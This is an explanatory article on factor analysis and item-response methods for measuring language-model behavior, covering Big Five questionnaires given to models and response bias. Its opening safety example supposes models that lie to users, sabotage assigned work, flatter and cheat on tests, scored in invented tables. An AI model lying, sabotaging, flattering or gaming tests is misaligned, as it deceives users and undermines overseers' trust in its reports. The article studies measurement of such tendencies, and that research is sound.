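# Factor Analysis of Language-Model Behavior and What Its Loadings Show

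## How factor analysis and item-response models work

Factor analysis is a statistical method that describes many correlated scores with a few unobserved variables, called factors. The psychologist Charles Spearman introduced it in 1904 to explain why people's scores on different mental tests rise and fall together. Psychologists have since used it to study intelligence, personality and mental illness, and over the past few years researchers have applied it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They give the models personality questionnaires or behavioral tests and look for a handful of traits that could explain the scores. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of this work, uses words like "personality" for systematic patterns in a model's responses and makes no claim about inner experience.

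Part of the interest in these methods comes from AI safety. If the models that lie to users most often also sabotage their assigned work most often, a single trait might explain both. If one does, a developer could test a few kinds of misbehavior and make a fair guess at the rest. If lying and sabotage vary separately, each needs its own test.

### One factor and four misbehaviors

Take each model's score for one behavior and standardize it, so that across all the models the scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Spearman's idea then comes down to one equation per behavior:

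score = loading × factor + a part specific to that score

The factor is one number per language model, such as the model's overall tendency to misbehave, and it appears in every behavior's equation. The loading is one number per behavior and gives the strength and sign of the relation between that behavior's score and the factor. The specific part is the rest of the score, which includes measurement error and anything peculiar to that behavior. By assumption, the specific parts are uncorrelated with the factor and with each other.

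That assumption implies that the correlation between any two scores should equal the product of their loadings. We can derive this by multiplying the equations for the two behaviors and averaging over all the models. Every term containing a specific part averages to zero and the squared factor averages to 1, which leaves only that product.

In an invented example, lying has a loading of .8, sabotage .7, flattering users .6 and cheating on tests .5.

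| Behavior | Loading | Variance the factor accounts for | Correlation with lying | Correlation with sabotage | Correlation with flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | .8 | 64% | | | |
| Sabotage | .7 | 49% | .56 | | |
| Flattery | .6 | 36% | .48 | .42 | |
| Cheating | .5 | 25% | .40 | .35 | .30 |

All four loadings have the same sign, so this is a general factor, and because every score measures a kind of misbehavior, it is a general misbehavior factor. Reversing the sign would make it a general alignment factor. Its share of the total variance is the average of the squared loadings, 43.5%. More than half of the variation between models on these tests is therefore specific to individual behaviors, even though every pair of behaviors correlates.

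In practice, researchers have only the correlations and must work back to the loadings. Here four loadings have to reproduce six correlations, so a one-factor model can fail to fit. A quick way to check the fit is to split the four behaviors into two pairs and multiply the correlation within one pair by the correlation within the other. With a single factor, all three possible splits give the same product, as they do here, where .56 × .30, .48 × .35 and .40 × .42 each equal .168. If flattery and cheating had correlated at .60 instead of .30, the first product would have doubled, and no single factor could have reproduced the table. With only three behaviors, three loadings can usually reproduce the three correlations exactly, whatever the data, so a one-factor result from three scores is very weak evidence for a single factor.

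The specific part may include stable behavior as well as noise. In *The seductive beauty of latent variable models*, Revelle (2024) reports that nine questionnaire items on impulsivity correlate only .11 with one another on average, yet people's answers to an item correlate .52 with their own answers to the same item several weeks later. Most of what is stable in those answers is therefore specific to that item. By the same reasoning, the 64% of the flattery score that the factor does not account for could be a steady tendency to flatter. Revelle also calls factors "convenient fictions" for organizing correlations, and the arithmetic above does not show that the factor causes the behaviors.

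### Components, rotation and the number of factors

Some papers report principal components instead of factors. A principal component is a weighted sum of the observed scores, with weights chosen to capture the most variance. It includes no unobserved variable and doesn't separate out the specific parts of the scores, so it absorbs a portion of each. In the four-behavior example, the first component has loadings of .83, .79, .73 and .65 and captures 57% of the variance, against 43.5% for the factor. In simulations, de Winter and Dodou's *Common Factor Analysis Versus Principal Component Analysis* also found that nonzero component loadings were inflated relative to factor loadings. Even with four unrelated scores, the first component captures at least 25% of the variance. A large first component is therefore weaker evidence of a shared trait than its percentage suggests.

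With two or more factors, the analyst can rotate the factors (turn the axes) and get new loadings that fit the correlations exactly as well. Suppose two tests of dishonesty correlate .65 with each other, two tests of recklessness also correlate .65, and neither dishonesty test correlates with either recklessness test. Two uncorrelated factors fit this pattern well, each with loadings of about .81 on its own pair of tests and 0 on the other pair. Rotating them can give an equally good fit in which all four tests load about .57 on the first factor, while on the second one pair loads .57 and the other −.57. Anyone who looked only at that first factor would conclude that there is a general factor, even though four of the six correlations between the tests are zero.

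Researchers choose a rotation that makes the loadings easy to interpret. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which studies models carrying out multi-step tasks with tools, used varimax. This rotation keeps the factors uncorrelated and spreads out the squared loadings within each factor, so that each score tends to load heavily on one factor and hardly at all on the others. It also tends to break up a general factor, so the lack of one after varimax is weak evidence against it. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used oblimin, which lets factors correlate, so a tendency common to all the tests can still appear as a correlation between the factors.

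Analysts also have to decide how many factors to keep, usually by parallel analysis, which uses eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the amount of variance along one component, in units of one standardized score's variance. The largest in the four-behavior example is 2.27, out of a total of 4. Under an old rule, analysts keep every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, but chance alone can easily produce larger values. With 80 respondents and 48 unrelated scores, the largest eigenvalue is about 3. Parallel analysis sets the threshold by simulation. Zhao and colleagues generated 500 sets of random numbers, each the same size as their data, and kept factors as long as each real eigenvalue exceeded the 95th percentile of the random ones at the same rank.

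The procedure still requires judgment. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a 2026 paper on benchmark scores, it gave five factors for the raw scores and six after the author removed the effect of model size. The sixth barely passed the threshold, and the author kept five. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, got 19 factors from 240 questionnaire items, attributed the number to over-extraction, and settled on five after comparing solutions with five to nine factors. Those five account for 31.2% of the variance.

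### Alpha, CFI, RMSEA and congruence

Cronbach's alpha, one of four statistics common in these studies, measures how closely the items of one scale go together. For k standardized items with an average correlation of r, it equals kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). The four misbehaviors have an average correlation of .42 and so an alpha of .74, which is respectable by the usual standards for human questionnaires. Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *On the Use, the Misuse, and the Very Limited Usefulness of Cronbach's Alpha*, defend alpha as a lower bound on the reliability of a test score. However, *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha* explains that it is poor evidence for a single trait. For example, twenty items in two unrelated sets of ten, with correlations of .5 inside each set and 0 between them, have an alpha of .86. Response habits can also raise alpha. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, warns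 that a model which endorses nearly every socially desirable item can produce both a high alpha and a single general factor.

The comparative fit index (CFI) and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measure how far the correlations that a set of factors predicts are from the observed ones. Both start from chi-square, a misfit statistic that should be close to the number of degrees of freedom if the factors are right. For example, fitting one factor to eight test scores from 101 language models involves 28 correlations and 8 loadings, which leaves 20 degrees of freedom. If chi-square is 30, it exceeds the degrees of freedom by 10. RMSEA divides this excess by the degrees of freedom and by the number of language models minus one, then takes the square root: √(10 / (20 × 100)) = .07. CFI divides the excess by that of a baseline in which no scores correlate, then subtracts the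 result from 1. If the baseline's excess is 292, CFI is 1 − 10/292 = .97.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues cite the conventions that an RMSEA below .06 indicates a close fit and a CFI above .95 an acceptable one. The hypothetical solution meets the CFI threshold but not the RMSEA threshold. Real studies also get this mixed result, especially when they have few scores, so a paper that reports only one of these measures deserves some suspicion.

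Tucker's congruence coefficient compares a factor across two datasets. It is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of loadings, so proportional lists score 1. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) follows the convention that .85 or more indicates the same factor. General factors reach that threshold easily. Reversing the loadings in the four-behavior example, so that lying has .5 and cheating has .8, still gives a congruence of .94 with the original, because every loading is positive.

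### Item-response models

Factor analysis in its basic form takes scores that vary by degree. Many safety tests instead produce a yes or a no for each item: the model refused a harmful request, or it complied. An item-response model gives the probability of each answer from the respondent's trait level and the properties of the item. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use the two-parameter version:

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

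Here θ is the language model's trait level, on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The item's difficulty, b, is the trait level at which the probability is one half. Its discrimination, a, sets how steeply the probability rises around that point. The function σ turns any number into a probability.

For an item with b = 0 and a = 2, moving from θ = −1 to θ = 1 raises the probability from .12 to .88. If a = .5, the same move raises it only from .38 to .62, so the answer reveals much less about a model's trait level. Discrimination plays the same role as a loading in factor analysis. Difficulty matters most in tests of rare misbehavior. On an item with a = 2 and b = 1, a model of average trait level misbehaves 12% of the time, and the item mainly distinguishes between models that are well above average.

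Statisticians measure an item's information at a given trait level as a²P(1 − P). At the item's own difficulty, this is 1 for the steep item and .0625 for the shallow one, so the steep item gives 16 times as much information. A short test of well-chosen items can therefore replace a much longer one. Unlike raw pass rates, trait estimates also stay on a common scale when different models have answered different items.

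Item-response models assume, much as Spearman did, that answers to different items are unrelated once the trait is accounted for. Two items with nearly identical wording violate this assumption. When one trait is not enough, researchers give each language model a level on several traits and each item a discrimination for each trait. This is factor analysis on yes-or-no data, so they again have to choose a rotation and the number of factors.

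### What counts as a respondent

In research on people, each respondent is a person, but with language models the researcher has to choose what counts as a respondent, and that choice changes what the correlations mean.

Zhao and colleagues used 80 different models and 79 measured features of behavior. In such data, two behaviors correlate positively if models that do more of one also tend to do more of the other. The question about lying and sabotage is also about differences between models. But models also differ in size, developer and release date, and two behaviors may correlate only because both changed from one generation to the next.

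Another option is to run one model many times. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) ran each model 100 times on each questionnaire to see how stable its scores were. All the runs share the same weights (the numbers fixed in training), so with the same prompt and settings, they differ only because the model picks its words partly at random. Correlations across such runs can show whether that randomness affects several answers together. They don't show why one model lies more than another, and Lin objects to analyses that treat 1,000 runs as 1,000 participants, because this makes the results look far more precise than they are. Contreras combined the two designs, running 25 models 15 times each for 375 rows of data. For questions about differences between models, the effective sample size is much closer to 25 than to 375.

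Researchers can also have a model play personas. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) added short self-descriptions, such as "I like to remodel homes", to the prompt and varied the wording of the instructions, producing 1,250 simulated response profiles per model. Correlations across these profiles show whether the personas' traits go together as human traits do. This measures how well the model reproduces patterns in human personality, which it could do perfectly without having a fixed personality of its own.

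The source of the variation supports this reading. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), 31 models answered a survey in the roles of 30 real respondents, 20 times for each role. On the one item the paper examines in detail, repeated answers in the same role had an average standard deviation of .21 points, compared with .55 between roles. Nearly all of the spread came from the persona text that the researchers had put in the prompt.

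Hunter and colleagues made 73 to 89 altered copies of each of three models, pushing each copy toward one trait through instructions, example answers or fine-tuning (further training on a small set of data). Correlations across copies of the same model show which traits change together when someone pushes on one of them, which is close to what a developer planning a fix would want to know. Developer and release date don't affect these correlations, because the copies all come from the same model. But the results depend heavily on which traits the copies are pushed toward. A set with ten copies pushed toward different kinds of dishonesty is more likely to produce a dishonesty factor than a set with only one such copy.

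Two behaviors can correlate in one of these samples and not in another without either result being wrong. If each new generation of models lies less and sabotages less, lying and sabotage will correlate strongly across models. But if researchers train copies of one model to lie, the copies' rate of sabotage may not change.

### Few models and many items

Studies that compare different models have few models to sample. *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*, a guide to building questionnaires, cites a scale that rates sample sizes for factor analysis: 50 respondents are "very poor", 100 "poor", 300 "good" and 1,000 or more "excellent". By that standard, almost every study of this kind has too small a sample. The guide adds that the character of the items matters more than the sample size, and Brooks et al. (2023) report that as few as 60 cases may be enough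 when each factor has at least seven items and the factors account for most of each item's variance. A score averaged over hundreds of test runs is less noisy than one person's answer to one question, so 80 models with well-measured behavior may be enough to find a few strong factors.

Single items are a harder case. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had 134 models with complete data on 5,055 items, which makes about 12.8 million correlations. At that sample size, two unrelated items will correlate beyond ±.17 about one time in twenty, so chance alone could produce more than 600,000 correlations of that size. Chance can also distort item-response models, because an item that happens to split the sample perfectly sends its estimated discrimination toward infinity. To measure this distortion, the team divided the models into two halves, picked the 25 most discriminating items of a harmful-request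 benchmark using one half, and re-estimated them on the other. The items retained 28% of their discrimination, or 68% when the team used priors (assumptions that pull extreme estimates back toward ordinary values). Before the factor analysis, the team reduced each benchmark to a single trait estimate per model, which left 8 scores per model instead of 5,055.

The models are also related to one another. Of the 192 the study started with, 36 belong to one developer's Qwen family, and two of the catalog entries the team retested appear to be the same model under two names. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers to base sample size on statistically independent units, not the raw count of responses. A list of models doesn't show how many independent units it contains. Ten versions from one family share much of their training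 data and methods, so they add less information than ten unrelated models would. Loadings from 134 models may therefore be as uncertain as loadings from a considerably smaller independent sample.

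## Human personality questionnaires given to language models: do the same factors appear?

Many of the questionnaires that researchers give to language models measure the Big Five, a widely used description of human personality. The five traits are openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency toward anxiety and low mood). Psychologists derived them from the words people use to describe one another. A respondent rates statements such as "I am the life of the party", usually from 1 to 5, and the score for each trait is the average rating of its statements.

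The five scores are based on the claim that answers correlate within a trait but much less between traits. People who call themselves talkative usually also call themselves outgoing, but knowing that someone is talkative helps little in guessing whether they are tidy. A factor analysis of human answers to a well-made Big Five questionnaire therefore gives loadings in five blocks, with each item loading heavily on the factor for its own trait and close to zero on the other four. Reverse-keyed items, on which agreement counts toward the low end of the trait, load with the opposite sign.

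### Why the five blocks matter

A language model will give some answer to almost any questionnaire item, so a researcher can nearly always calculate a score. The score means what a person's score means only if the trait affects answers in the same way in models and people, a condition psychologists call measurement invariance. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) explain that, at a given trait level, the probability of each answer must not depend on the respondent's group. This requires every item to have the same loading for models and people. Psychologists check for invariance even when they take a questionnaire from one human population to another.

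Suppose "I am talkative" and "I am reserved" have loadings of opposite sign in people but the same sign in a model. The usual scoring reverses the second item before averaging, so the model's two answers partly cancel, and its "extraversion" score reflects little of what they have in common.

Human-looking averages are much weaker evidence that a questionnaire works than the five blocks are. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) cites a sample in which people's average scores on the five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66. A program that answered 5 to every item would score exactly 3 on any scale with equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, so it would look like a fairly ordinary person. Its identical answers could not produce the five blocks.

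### Models in the role of many people

Serapio-García and colleagues made the best-known case that the questionnaires carry over to language models, in a 2023 preprint that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025. They tested 18 models, including versions of PaLM, Llama 2 and GPT, on two Big Five questionnaires, of 300 and 44 items, and 11 tests of related characteristics. For each model, they combined 50 self-descriptions with 25 variations in the wording of the instructions and the answer scale to produce 1,250 profiles. They presented one item at a time so that no answer could influence a later one.

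The team tested whether a trait's scores on the two questionnaires agreed, and whether they correlated more strongly with each other than with the scores for other traits, by at least .40 on average. Some models met the study's standards for reliability and validity, and the evidence was better for larger models and for those trained to follow instructions. Adding trait adjectives to the prompt moved the scores up or down across nine levels and changed the social media posts that the models wrote.

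A model could pass all of those checks without producing five blocks of loadings, and the study covers factor structure only in an exploratory appendix. Ordinary factor analysis is poorly suited to this kind of data because it treats the rows as independent respondents, but here each self-description appears in 25 rows and each wording in 50. A wording that shifts every answer upward would make items correlate for reasons unrelated to personality.

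In 2023, Sühr and colleagues tested for the five-factor pattern by giving a 60-item Big Five questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They used personas from Serapio-García's team and collected 100 completed questionnaires for each setup. No model produced the pattern in any setup. GPT-4 partly separated forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items and the other two hardly did, which fits the models' tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content.

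The table gives their results from the setup where each model played personas and could see its earlier answers. The human fit figures come from a different Big Five questionnaire, with 50 items.

| Respondents | Cronbach's alpha | CFI, five factors | RMSEA, five factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | .94 | .32 | .39 |
| GPT-3.5 | .72 | .36 | .10 |
| GPT-4 | .92 | .58 | .12 |
| People | .87 | .71 | .07 |

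By alpha, the questionnaire works as well for GPT-4 and Llama 2 as for people, but the five factors fit the models' answers worse. Even for people, the fit is well below the usual CFI threshold of .95. Replacing each trait's single factor with factors for its three subscales, one trait at a time, raised the average CFI from .79 to .90 for people but lowered it from .78 to .55 for GPT-4. So people's answers have a finer structure within traits that GPT-4's answers don't share. Some of the disorder in the models' loadings is probably due to chance, since there were only 100 questionnaires for 60 items.

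All three models are now obsolete, and later studies have found a much closer match to human patterns. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, gave models the Big Five answers of 816 people and had the models answer nine other questionnaires as those people would. The correlations between questionnaires strongly resembled the human ones.

*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) reports a similar experiment with data from 272 Taiwanese students who completed seven questionnaires on subjects such as empathy, loneliness and life satisfaction. Each of 14 versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 received a student's answers to one questionnaire and predicted that student's answers to the other six. The larger versions came closer to the human pattern of strong and weak correlations, but they also exaggerated it.

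The team measured the exaggeration with a slope, which is how much the predicted correlations rise for each unit of rise in the human ones. A slope of 1 means the differences between correlations are the right size. The smallest instruction-tuned models had slopes of about .5 and the largest reached 1.53, so a difference of .20 between two human correlations became about .31 in that model's predictions. In models with at least 7 billion parameters, slopes were still between 1.19 and 1.39 after the team corrected for measurement error in the human answers.

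A likely reason is that people are only loosely predictable. Two equally extraverted students can differ in loneliness because one of them has just moved to a new city. In Spearman's equation, such differences belong to the specific part of each score. A model given only the extraversion answers cannot predict that part, so its predictions keep the general pattern and drop the exceptions. The prompt also encouraged this by asking for answers "maintaining consistency with this psychological profile". Liu and colleagues explain the exaggeration as the removal of measurement noise. However, some slopes stay above 1 after the correction, which noise alone cannot explain but which could reflect stable differences between people that one questionnaire doesn't capture.

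Hsu and colleagues also computed, for each subscale, the direction in which a model's internal activity shifts when the profile in the prompt changes from low scores to high ones. In the largest instruction-tuned version of Qwen, the similarities between these directions correlated .66 with the human correlations between subscales. In the seven base versions (models without instruction training), this figure never exceeded .14. The largest base version of Qwen still had a slope of 1.28, so a model can exaggerate human correlations even when its internal directions do not closely match them. The team does not claim that the arrangement of these directions produces the answers.

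If correlations between traits are exaggerated enough, the traits can no longer be told apart. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as stand-ins for survey respondents, reports an average correlation between items of .36 in the typical set of simulated answers, compared with .22 among 263 people. The first component explained 49% of the variance in the simulated answers and 28% in the human ones. *Plausible but Not Valid* describes the same problem in a work survey, where subscales that are distinct in people merged into a single direction. Its results also cast doubt on Tucker's congruence coefficient as a check. On a work-engagement questionnaire, the coefficients for 10 of 37 models were within the range produced by randomly shuffled items, even when they exceeded the conventional cutoff of .85. In *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025), questionnaire items about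 students' learning strategies, interest in the material and self-regulation all loaded on one factor, even for the two most promising models.

Models can also often identify which trait a questionnaire item measures from its wording. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), their average F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, was between .69 and .83 depending on the questionnaire. Han (2026), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, studied 21 models and found strong signs that they had memorized items from popular questionnaires, including the 44-item Big Five one, and could adjust their answers to reach a target score. Both abilities would help a model give its personas the right correlations.

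### One model answering hundreds of times

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) used no personas, which might seem to give a fairer test of the models' own traits. In *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, they compared 365 people with about 400 runs each of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo on two questionnaires. One had 60 items on six traits, including honesty-humility, and the other had 42 items on "dark" traits such as cruelty and entitlement.

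GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items in every run, which made factor analysis of its answers impossible. The other two models' answers to the dark-trait items shared too little variance to analyze. On the six-trait questionnaire, people's answers produced recognizable factors, but these two models' answers did not. In both models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items.

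Scale totals from the same data can mislead. In people, honesty and humility correlated between −.33 and −.57 with the four dark traits. GPT-4's correlations were weaker, around −.23, but in the same direction, so a researcher who checked only the totals might have called the questionnaires valid for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty, but its cruelty scores also rose with its honesty scores (r = .40), which makes little sense if the two scales measure what they measure in people.

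In *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation*, Münker (2025) gave six open models a 32-item questionnaire about four styles of humor, 1,000 times each. He compared the 496 correlations between items with those from 1,071 people, using cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. Random subsamples of 100 people averaged .82 in similarity to one another. The models' similarity to people averaged .05, and the highest was .16. A method that groups related items recovered the four styles from the human answers, but not from any of the four models whose answers varied enough for the method to work.

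Neither study is good evidence about traits, though, because all of a model's runs share the same weights. The human equivalent would be one person filling in the same questionnaire hundreds of times, whereas the Big Five describes how people differ from each other. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis depends on treating a model as a population instead of an individual.

The problem is especially clear in Münker's follow-up, which showed the model each item without conversation history. Every answer was a separate random draw, so two items could correlate only by chance, whatever the model was like. The smaller Qwen model's similarity to people, the highest in the main experiment at .164, fell to .004. In the main experiment, the models could see their previous five answers, which gave them a way to be consistent, but the correlations still looked nothing like people's.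 These data can't establish Münker's conclusion that models organize psychological concepts in a fundamentally different way from humans, because they mostly record how chance in one answer carries over to the next.

### Different models as respondents

Comparing many models comes closest to the design of human personality studies. In *Personality Without Persons*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. They first assessed whether the items in five candidate questionnaires make sense for a language model. The original human items did not meet their standard, but items adapted for language models could.

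The five factors did not appear. Four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of .92 or more, meaning any two of the four shared at least about 85% of their variance. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores, so the questionnaire barely distinguished one model from another.

Similar training could explain both findings. The team's comparison of base models with their instruction-tuned versions suggested that alignment training shifts scores toward socially desirable traits. If most developers train their models to give answers that sound kind, organized and calm, the models will have similar scores. The remaining differences will largely reflect how far each model has moved in that direction, and several traits will rise or fall together.

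In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) widened the comparison by giving 50 models 45 human questionnaires, on subjects from personality and values to well-being. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model. The first principal component of those scores captured 47.1% of the variance and the second 12.0%. If the 45 scores were unrelated, the first component would capture only about 8% in a sample of 50 models, so chance can't explain its size.

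The method favors a large first component. Each questionnaire's score gives the most weight to whatever separates the models most on that questionnaire, so a habit that affects answers on every questionnaire would tend to dominate all 45 scores. The 47.1% is also compatible with the 3% that Zierahn's team found, because Plisiecki's team standardized the scores. Standardizing rescales the differences between models to the same overall size on every questionnaire, however small they were originally.

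Plisiecki and colleagues call this component the Pinocchio dimension. Models at one end more readily endorse statements about feelings and bodily sensations, and models at the other end lean toward socially desirable answers. When the team asked models to answer as a typical human would, they disagreed less on many items about inner life, such as imagery and inner speech. That fits the idea that the component reflects how readily models claim experiences as their own. But this interpretation is partial, because the six properties that human raters judged for 289 items, including inner-life content and social desirability, together explained 22.1% of the variation in how items correlate with the component.

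A developer's house style alone also doesn't explain the component. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-Pro come from the same developer, but GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, the lowest of the 50 models. The highest score was 8.05.

### No stable traits, or traits unlike ours

The human factors may be missing because models have no stable traits and their answers depend on the prompt and on chance. Models may also have stable traits that human questionnaires miss, because psychologists chose the items to tell people apart. A failed factor analysis is compatible with both explanations. Either way, as Sühr and colleagues argued in 2023, a model's score on a human test does not mean what the same score would mean for a person.

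Some of the evidence favors the first explanation. In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) reviewed earlier studies to see whether models meet six characteristics of human personality traits, such as stability over time and influence on behavior, and concluded that models fully meet none of them. The evidence against consistency across situations is especially extensive. Scores change with the wording of the prompt, the assigned personality and the conversation partner. The review still allows that models may have stable characteristics of another kind, such as how strictly they follow instructions.

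The Pinocchio dimension fits the second explanation better. If answers depended only on chance, the same models would not differ in the same direction across dozens of questionnaires. But a stable difference may still be a habit of responding rather than a trait. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) attributes most of the variation between 56 models on a Big Five questionnaire to response bias.

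Sühr and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should build new tests for AI instead of using human ones. They compare giving human tests to AI to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but nobody would take a reading of 0 to mean that the robot is dead.

One argument against giving human questionnaires to language models rests on how psychologists construct them. Psychologists choose the behavior they want to cover, propose traits that might explain it, and write items for a particular population. They then test the items on a sample of that population and revise them until the loadings support the intended traits. Language models are not part of that population, so their loadings may differ, and some of the traits, such as anxiety, may have no counterpart in a model. A test for AI would start from how models differ from one another. Contreras did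 this, and the resulting factors (responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity) do not match the Big Five.

The argument is a convincing reason not to read a model's extraversion score as extraversion, but a weaker reason to abandon human questionnaires, since a mislabeled score can still help predict behavior. A test built for AI would also face many of the same difficulties. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many derived from a few pretrained ones, and that nobody has settled what a representative sample of models would be. An item could also load differently in two models with different fine-tuning, and a test that works for current models may not work for their successors.

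Researchers who study models have one large advantage over psychologists because they can repeat a question to the same model with a single detail changed, such as the order of the answer options, and see whether the score differs.

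## Response bias and instability in questionnaire answers

Someone who rates "I worry about things" at 4 out of 5 may be anxious or may just tend to pick 4s. Reverse-keyed items can distinguish the two. An anxious person should disagree with "I keep my cool", while a person who tends to pick 4s will agree with it too. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff used this contrast to measure how much of the difference between models comes from response bias.

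### Separating trait from bias

Their equation for a single answer, x, is:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

The midpoint of the answer scale is m, which is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The respondent's trait level, θ, is on that same scale. The keying, k, is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The bias, b, is positive for a respondent who leans toward the high end of the scale and negative for one who leans toward the low end, and ε is noise. Over many items the noise mostly averages out, so on a 5-point scale a respondent's average ratings come to:

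forward-keyed average = θ + b

reverse-keyed average = 6 − θ + b

These are raw ratings, before the usual scoring flips the reverse-keyed ones. The trait shifts the two averages in opposite directions, while the bias shifts them in the same direction. The trait is therefore 3 plus half the difference between the averages, and the bias is half their sum minus 3.

| | Forward-keyed average | Reverse-keyed average | Trait | Bias |
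|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 4 | 2 | 3 + (4 − 2)/2 = 4 | (4 + 2)/2 − 3 = 0 |
| Respondent B | 4 | 4 | 3 + (4 − 4)/2 = 3 | (4 + 4)/2 − 3 = +1 |

On a neuroticism scale, A agrees with the forward-keyed items about worrying and disagrees with the reverse-keyed items about keeping cool, which indicates high neuroticism and no bias. B agrees equally with both kinds. If the scale had only forward-keyed items, B would look as anxious as A.

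The same equations give a test for a whole group. Let t be the distance of one respondent's trait from the group average, and d the distance of that respondent's bias from the group average. The forward-keyed average then differs from the group's by d + t, and the reverse-keyed average by d − t. Multiplying the two gives d² − t², and averaging this over all respondents gives the covariance:

covariance = variance of bias − variance of trait

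Because a correlation has the same sign as the covariance, a positive correlation between the two averages means that respondents differ more in bias than in trait, and a negative one means that they differ more in trait. If trait and bias are independent, bias makes up (1 + r)/2 of the variation between respondents, where r is the correlation. This share is 0 at r = −1, 1/2 at r = 0 and 1 at r = +1.

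### Bias in 56 models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 instruction-tuned models and compared the results with archived answers from 20,993 people. They treated each model as one respondent and presented every item in a fresh conversation at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model choose its most probable answer. The table gives the correlations between the averages for forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items.

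| Respondents | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 models | +.73 | +.64 | +.81 | +.61 | +.68 |
| 51 models that varied their answers | +.63 | +.57 | +.74 | +.55 | +.59 |
| 20,993 people | −.73 | −.74 | −.75 | −.69 | −.82 |

By the formula above, bias accounts for 81 to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16% between people. Five of the models answered all 300 items with the same number, but leaving them out only lowers the range to 78 to 87%. Misread negation doesn't seem to explain the result either. Language models often misread negated sentences, and reverse-keyed items tend to contain words like "not", but dropping the negated items changed the correlations by .08 at most.

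A high share of bias may mean that the models are very biased, or that similar training left them with few other differences. The 10 to 19% that the equation assigns to traits may not be personality, because the equation also counts socially desirable answers as trait. A respondent who wants to look good will both deny worrying and claim to keep cool.

Some models lean toward the high end of the scale and others toward the low end, so the bias isn't simply a habit of agreeing. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports the same split on yes-or-no questions, where some models strongly favor "yes" and others "no". The biased models include current reasoning models.

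Larger models were only slightly less biased. Among the 46 open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the correlation between size and the amount of bias ranged from −.14 to −.25, too weak to rule out chance. The ten proprietary models were less biased. They roughly matched the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but had about twice the median person's bias on openness and extraversion. Meyer and colleagues prefer to compare models with the average of everyone's answers, which removes the noise in individual answers. By that standard, the proprietary models are still consistently more biased than people. But averaging also cancels real biases that point in opposite directions, so this comparison exaggerates how much more biased the models are.

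Those ten were three Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.4, two Qwen models, one Gemini and one Grok. The study rightly treats their results as descriptive. With only ten models, a correlation of +.4 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −.3 to +.8. The figure of 81 to 90% mainly describes open models of modest size and could be much lower for frontier models.

### How the choice of items creates reliability and a profile

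Bias can make a questionnaire look reliable. Suppose a scale has ten items and bias alone makes any two raw answers correlate .60. If all ten items are forward-keyed, Cronbach's alpha is .94. If five are reverse-keyed, the scoring flips those answers, so 25 of the 45 item pairs correlate −.60 and the other 20 still correlate +.60. The average correlation falls to −.07 and alpha drops below zero, although the models' raw answers are as biased as before.

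Meyer and colleagues found almost exactly this pattern when they added 24 measures of risk taking to the Big Five scales. Some of the 24 are behavioral tasks, such as choosing between lotteries. In these tasks, the equivalent of reverse keying is to make A the riskier option in some rounds and B in others. A model that always picks B then looks bold in some rounds and cautious in others.

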